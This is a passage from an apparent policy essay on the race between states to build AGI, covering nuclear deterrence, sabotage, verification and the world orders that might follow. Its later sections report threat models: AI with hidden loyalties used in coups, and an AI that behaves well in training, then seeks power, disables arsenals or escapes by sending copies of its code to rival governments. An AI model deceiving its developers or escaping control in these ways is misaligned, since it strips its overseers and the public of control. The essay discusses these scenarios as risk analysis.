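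The hardest problem is that the racing state may refuse to stop. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so even a 20 percent perceived chance of finishing despite the sabotage is good reason to carry on. The saboteur would then have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and MIRI warns that such threats are more likely to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

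Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still be useful, because a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These consequences could dissuade a government already unsure about racing, but probably not one that expected to become the only nuclear power.

### Protection, punishment and reassurance

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its projects well enough that an attack would probably fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or reassure its rivals that they would be better off not attacking. Punishment works least well against secret sabotage because it is hard to attribute. Reassurance could include sharing technology, which would give a rival something to lose if it attacked.

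Protection conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Under the "AGI Rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in April 2026, the United States would protect itself by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against the weapons that rivals build with AI. The goal is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however it arrives, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

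Mazarr's similar proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. It also includes better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to prevent the other from retaliating, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten to strike first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for resilience on economic grounds, because a country slightly better at coping with AI accidents could gradually build a decisive competitive edge.

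Protection is most stabilizing when the weaker state uses it for its nuclear forces. If China were confident that its missiles and command system would survive, an American lead in AI would frighten it less. But when the leader protects its data centres, its rivals lose their least violent way of stopping it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state like Russia might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. The leader would therefore have to combine protection with convincing evidence that it was not preparing to disarm anyone.

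### Building AGI together

If rivals built AGI jointly, neither would have to fear coming second. In RAND's model, a country gains nothing by accelerating if *A* and *B* are equal. The same is true in Tan's model if the country that comes second gets half the prize. With the numbers used earlier, a 44 percent share would be enough to stop either country from releasing AGI before its expected benefits outweighed the risks to both.

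Tan suggests a treaty that would require the winner to share its gains. But a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the treaty, and the losers could not enforce it. In a joint project, both sides would already have the system, so neither would depend on the other's promise to share it. Each would still have to trust the other not to use their joint discoveries in a faster, secret project at home. They would also have to agree on where to put the computers, because the host could seize them.

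Kreps considers a single AGI under United Nations control politically and technically implausible, and proposes separate national systems with common rules for testing their forecasts. This would require much less of governments and might prevent some misunderstandings, but it would not stop one country's system from getting far ahead.

### Limits that rivals can check

States could also agree not to build superintelligence, or to build it slowly, and inspect each other for compliance. Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and a country's economy would not depend on it. But in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so inspectors would need access to a country's commercial and military secrets to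 tell them apart. For now Vaynman and Volpe have the better argument, since the same data centre can train a chatbot or a system that designs weapons.

One proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military AI easier to recognize through measures such as separate hardware. Companies would have a reason to join because governments might pay more for products that met the cartel's standard and exclude companies that didn't comply. This could make military AI easier to count, but a state could still use a civilian system to design a submarine detector.

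Brundage would start with the chips. A few companies, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands, make most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so outsiders can estimate how much computing power a country has. They would find it harder to discover who was using a data centre and for what, and better algorithms let a country do more with the same chips. Brundage hopes special hardware could confirm that an AI system stays within agreed limits without revealing how it works.

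MIRI would set the limit earlier, on chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, before anyone built dangerous AI. This would give inspectors more warning but also delay some of AI's benefits.

Imperfect inspections can still deter cheating. In the example based on RAND's model, cheating was worthwhile only if AGI had more than a 42 percent chance of arriving before the rival noticed. Suppose a secret accelerated programme has an even chance of reaching AGI within a year. If inspectors would discover it within three months, its chance of succeeding first is only about 16 percent. If they would take a year, the chance is 50 percent, which is high enough to make cheating worthwhile.

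Tan warns that inspections could become destabilizing near the end of the race. They reassure both countries as long as they show that neither is close to AGI. If they showed that one was about to finish, the other might rush to release an unsafe system. Inspectors would therefore need to enforce a limit well short of AGI, so that neither side was ever a few weeks from winning.

The leader also has to want an agreement. A limit that stopped the United States and China at the same level would erase the American lead, while one that preserved the lead would be hard for China to accept. If the United States slowed its AI development alone, it would have to guess how much of its lead it could safely give up. Under a verified agreement, it would at least know what China was doing.

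Governments that could not agree on AI might still limit the hardware needed for a disarming strike. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting missile defences, partly because such defences could make a first strike more tempting. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A modern version could restrict orbital interceptors and fleets of submarine-hunting drones, both easier to count than AI systems. It would not prevent cyberattacks, but a state that wanted to disarm Russia or China would probably have to break the treaty openly, years before it was ready to strike.

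## What international order would follow?

If one state won the AI race, the international order would depend on whether the winner's rivals could still retaliate, what its leaders wanted, and whether those leaders controlled their own AI, so the winner would not automatically rule the world. The table lists five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What would produce it | How it would work | What could end it |
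|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal powers deter each other | Rivals protect their arsenals in time | The leader dominates many non-nuclear states but avoids attacking nuclear ones | Better disarming weapons, or rivals catching up |
| Nuclear primacy with restraint | The leader could disarm its rivals but chooses not to | Rivals keep arsenals that they no longer fully trust | A new government, a crisis, or rivals rebuilding secure forces |
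| A hierarchy of clients | The leader disarms its rivals but leaves their governments in place | Clients run their own domestic affairs but obey the leader on defence and AI | Overstretch, revolt or secret rearmament |
| Direct world government | The leader's AI can police and administer other countries | One authority enforces its laws everywhere | A coup, a split at the top, or loss of control over the AI |
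| Shared control of advanced AI | Several states govern the strongest systems together | No member can use those systems alone | One member seizes the shared system or secretly builds its own |

One outcome could also turn into another. A state that held back under one president might disarm its rivals under the next.

### Unequal powers that deter each other

This would resemble the world after the Soviet collapse in 1991, when the United States had no military equal but could not safely attack Russia or China. Political scientists call a system of independent states with only one great power "unipolar", and they have long disagreed about how durable it is.

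Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), expected unipolarity to end soon. He argued that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if a dominant power behaves well, other states worry about how it will behave later, so they arm or form alliances against it, as European states did against Napoleon. William Wohlforth, in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful because the American lead was so large that other states would lose more by opposing the United States than by going along with it.

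Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that several great powers would quickly emerge after the Cold War, but they did not. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, finds that by measures of capability the United States and China now form a two-power system. Wohlforth still considers the world unipolar, though the Cato Institute disputes this. China caught up mainly through economic growth, helped by trade with the United States, and did not need a grand alliance.

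Nuno Monteiro's argument depends on rivals having nuclear weapons, unlike the basic arguments of Waltz and Wohlforth. His *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) argues that a rising power with a nuclear arsenal can feel safe without matching the leader's army and navy. It may therefore accept second place, as long as the leader does not try to hold back its economy. If AI made the rising power's arsenal vulnerable, it could no longer accept second place. It would need better AI, stronger conventional forces and more allies, so the system would become much less stable.

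Even a lasting unipolar system might not be peaceful. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Monteiro calculates that the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. Great powers spent only 16 percent of their years at war between 1946 and 1989. In *Article Review 17* (2012), Wohlforth replies that the figure for the United States mostly reflects the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that by other measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organized violence, the world had never been so peaceful.

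Monteiro's comparison also exaggerates the change, because the Cold War figure is an average for the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States fought in Korea or Vietnam in about 13 of those 44 years, or 30 percent, so its own rate roughly doubled after the Cold War.

Monteiro argues that these wars happen because a state that defies the leader is in danger if it can't deter an attack and has no other great power to protect it. Every state he lists as able to deter the United States has nuclear weapons. If the leader disarmed Russia and China, it could threaten them much as the United States threatened Iraq.

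### A leader that holds back

The United States may already have passed up one chance to disarm a nuclear rival. Monteiro, citing Lieber and Press, wrote in 2011 that it had a chance to destroy Russia's nuclear arsenal in a first strike. It did not attack, and Russia modernized its missiles. This is weak evidence of restraint, because American presidents may never have believed such a strike would work.

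In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that a dominant state has a reason to limit itself. In his account, the winner of a major war knows its advantage will shrink, so it can gain by accepting rules and institutions that restrain it now but will still favour it when it is weaker. Other states accept the arrangement because it makes the winner more predictable.

Suppose the winner could get its way in 90 percent of disputes today but expects to do so in only 50 percent in the future. If it gives both periods equal weight, it should accept rules that would let it win 75 percent throughout, since it would average only 70 percent by dominating. But if it expects to win 90 percent of disputes forever, it would do better without those rules.

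Ikenberry's argument applies even if rivals have no nuclear weapons. The United States helped found the United Nations in 1945 and NATO in April 1949, before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. But the argument depends on the leader expecting to decline, or at least needing other countries' cooperation. In 1949 the United States needed allies against the Soviet army. A state with a permanent lead in AI and an automated economy might need neither allies nor foreign workers.

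Waltz doubts that institutions restrain strong states. The United States created the Bretton Woods monetary system, then abandoned its central rule in 1971 when that rule no longer suited American interests. An AI leader could similarly withdraw from a treaty that protected its rivals' arsenals.

The leader could make its restraint more believable by accepting limits, verified by inspection, on its interceptors and submarine-hunting drones. But if these limits made its rivals' weapons secure again, it would lose its nuclear primacy, so it could not fully reassure its rivals while keeping the option of disarming them.

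### A hierarchy of clients

After a disarming strike, the leader could leave foreign governments in office and control only what threatened it. Those governments might set their own taxes and school curriculums but have to admit weapons inspectors and get permission to train large AI systems.

Waltz expects other states to resist concentrated power but gives examples of a dominant state preventing this. The United States did so among its allies in Western Europe, and the countries of the Western Hemisphere were too weak and divided to unite against it despite "ample provocation". The first state with AGI might have a similar relationship with the whole world.

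Balancing has often failed in other periods too. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) studied international systems outside modern Europe and found many cases in which one state came to dominate. In ancient China, rival kingdoms repeatedly allied against the state of Qin, but Qin had conquered them all by 221 BC.

A nuclear monopoly would make other states more eager to resist but less able to. Waltz notes that the losers of earlier great wars could soon find partners because several great powers had survived. After a successful disarming strike, an alliance of Russia, China and India might have far more people than the leader but would have no nuclear weapons. The balancing argument can therefore explain why even states without nuclear weapons would resist, but they would need such weapons, or some substitute, to succeed.

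A nuclear monopoly might not be enough to create the hierarchy. Monteiro does not count the United States as the only great power during its nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, because the Soviet army balanced it in Europe and Asia. The AI leader would need conventional superiority too. If it could control every other state's foreign policy, Monteiro's theory of unipolarity would not apply, because the system would no longer consist of independent states.

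Overstretch could still weaken such a hierarchy. Robots would make foreign garrisons cheaper, which answers part of Waltz's argument. But Waltz also cites a study of 336 political systems by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, who blamed imperial decay mainly on the misuse of concentrated power. Cheap robots would not stop a ruler from starting foolish wars or ignoring bad news, and might make both easier.

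### One government for the world

World government could also emerge from an AI project that did not set out to create it, according to a tentative Forethought note on AGI and world government. The board of the first AGI project would probably have final authority over what its systems do. If an intelligence explosion put those systems far ahead of all others, the project could automate the economy, build an army, disarm other states and stop them from developing superintelligence. Forethought argues that the project would then decide what happened to the world, even if it chose to give its power away.

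How likely an AI project is to become a world government depends on how fast and how far AI improves, and on whether the project needs outside suppliers. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to do so, because its own government could take it over. A government project would be harder to stop, though other countries could threaten to go to war or withhold chip-making equipment unless it shared its AI. These threats would work only if the countries made them early enough and the leading country could not quickly replace the equipment.

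The result would be one form of Bostrom's singleton, a world with one supreme authority. The term also covers a democratic world republic and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but this is not a prediction that one country will conquer the others.

A singleton could do some things that rival states find very hard, such as ending arms races. It could also be fairly unobtrusive, enforcing only two rules, against building nuclear weapons and against building a rival superintelligence, and leaving everything else to local governments. But it would still have to decide what counted as a violation, and nobody could overrule it.

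Bostrom's main worry is that a bad world government would have no outside competitors. When a country is badly run today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and its citizens can see that others live better. A world government could remove all three pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last indefinitely. Direct rule could therefore be the most durable of the five outcomes, if its leaders stayed united and kept control of their AI.

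### Shared control

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are insecure both when nothing restrains rival states and when one ruler dominates them all. His alternative is a union whose members restrain each other, modeled on the early United States, where the states shared a government but kept their own militias. That union broke down in civil war in 1861, so dividing power does not guarantee peace.

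Deudney argues that nuclear weapons give states a strong reason to accept such limits, because none can protect itself from the others. A leading state that had disarmed all the others would no longer have that reason. Deudney's warning about concentrated power would still apply, but the other states would need a different way to restrain the leading state, such as having their own copies of its AI or controlling chips it could not replace.

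Forethought proposes sharing control among a coalition of democracies. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries did not have far more influence per person than large ones. The shares would stay fixed because AGI could allow populations, including digital citizens, to grow very rapidly. Members would renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, when they understood the technology better.

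Sharing control of the project among several democratic leaders could make it less likely to become autocratic. Forethought supposes that each leader has a 20 percent chance of having authoritarian ambitions. If four leaders would all have to cooperate to make the project autocratic, and their ambitions were independent, the chance that all four had them would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

But the leaders' ambitions might not be independent. If there were a 5 percent chance that a war or terrorist attack would push all four towards authoritarian rule, the total risk would be at least 5 percent. And if all the data centres were in one country, its leader might be able to seize them without the other three, which would bring the risk back to 20 percent. The members would therefore need physical control as well as votes. They could get it, for example, by keeping essential equipment or working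 copies of the AI in several countries.

A coalition of democracies would also leave out China and Russia, which could deter it from attacking them if they still had secure nuclear weapons. Without those weapons, they would see the coalition's power as rule by a foreign empire, even though its members shared control among themselves.

### Would the spread of AI end a monopoly?

AI models have so far spread within months, but the leading state might try to stop this once it had a nuclear monopoly. Bostrom notes that a state with a decisive lead could use that lead to prevent others from catching up. It could ban large data centres abroad, control chip factories and sabotage projects that broke its rules.

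Such controls would get harder to enforce over time. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Suppose the first AGI needed 100,000 chips and the number required halved every year. After ten years, a rival would need only about 98, which could fit in an ordinary building. The leader would have to find that building among millions of others, or confiscate most of the world's advanced chips.

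Another country could develop AGI without ending the nuclear monopoly. It would still need fissile material, which takes enrichment plants or reactors, and these are much harder to copy than software. The leader would also have had ten years to improve its own AI and defences. A rival that reached the leader's old level might be no more of a threat to it than a country building 1940s bombers today would be to the US Air Force.

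The spread of AI is therefore more dangerous to the monopoly if it gives weaker states another way to deter the leader. Rendall and colleagues mention warnings that AI could help states or other groups invent new biological weapons. A state that had lost its nuclear weapons might threaten to use one of these instead, though it might not be able to protect its own people. To stay safe, the leader would have to police biology laboratories as well as reactors and data centres, which would push it further from a loose hierarchy towards direct rule.

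### Who would control the leading state?

A country's nuclear monopoly might in practice belong to a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover.

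Past coups have needed many people to cooperate. Soviet hardliners failed to remove Mikhail Gorbachev from power in August 1991 partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, an order that robots built to obey the hardliners would have carried out.

A forum essay, *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*, argues that whoever controlled the first superintelligence could defeat the army and ignore Congress, so a world dictatorship would probably follow even if a democracy won the race. This assumes that one person controls the system and that nobody else has anything comparable. If the courts, the opposition and several companies had powerful AI too, a would-be dictator would face much more resistance.

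Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several institutions access to advanced AI, training it to refuse to help with coups, and auditing it for hidden loyalties. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) adds a strategic reason for dispersing power, arguing that the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralization. But sharing the technology widely at home also makes it easier for foreign spies to steal.

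A coup could suddenly turn a restrained leading state into a conqueror, because the new ruler would inherit the ability to disarm other states. A nuclear monopoly would also make the coup harder to reverse, because other governments could not safely shelter or arm the opposition. If the leading state ruled the world directly, its opponents would have no other country to flee to.

### Would people be in control at all?

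Rendall and colleagues warn that superintelligence could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy and then put itself at the top. An AI system could behave well in training for reasons its developers misunderstood, then pursue different goals once it had more freedom. It could harm people without hating them if it pursued resources they needed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

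This risk is closely connected to the claim about nuclear monopoly. A system that could disable eight foreign arsenals without being able to inspect them might more easily disable its own government's arsenal, to which it would already be connected. A leader could reduce the danger by using several narrower systems, each with limited access. But a disarming strike would require close coordination between sensors, missiles and cyberattacks, which would give the leader a reason to connect those systems.

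Rivalry between states could help an AGI escape. Rendall and colleagues quote a suggestion that it could send copies of its code to governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A country that had just lost its nuclear weapons might be tempted to accept.

*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* is more optimistic about rule by an AI. It argues that a superintelligence with no competitors would benefit from keeping people productive, just as a dictator who expects to stay in power has a reason not to ruin the country. This is plausible as long as the AI benefits from human work. If machines could do that work more cheaply, the AI would lose this reason to look after people.

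### What could other countries do?

Countries other than the leading state would have the most choice while at least two powers could still deter each other. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt later got the money from the Soviet Union. A country that disliked one power's terms for access to AI could similarly turn to the other, but under a nuclear monopoly it might have no alternative.

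Allies could build their own nuclear weapons before the leader could stop them. Waltz thought Japan was months or less from being able to do this and predicted that its reluctance would fade. More than 25 years later, Japan still has no bomb, so states that can build nuclear weapons do not always do so. Waltz also suggested that Britain and France could merge their nuclear forces and make Europe a major military power. Both measures would help only if the resulting forces could survive a disarming strike.

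A few middle powers could bargain with their technology. Forethought names the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea as critical to the supply of chips, which gives them a strong claim to a place in a joint AI project. This advantage might not last, because AGI could help the leader make what they supply at home. These countries would therefore need to secure voting rights, or their own copies of the AI, while the leader still depended on them.

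Most other countries have neither nuclear weapons nor a vital role in making chips. They could offer the leader minerals, electricity or sites for data centres, preferably as a group so that it could not play them off against each other. Forethought thinks outsiders should get major benefits from AGI and credible assurances about their sovereignty. The leader would have a selfish reason to agree before its lead was secure, because frightened outsiders might otherwise steal its AI or attack its data centres. Once the leader no longer feared theft or attack, outsiders would have to rely on its goodwill.
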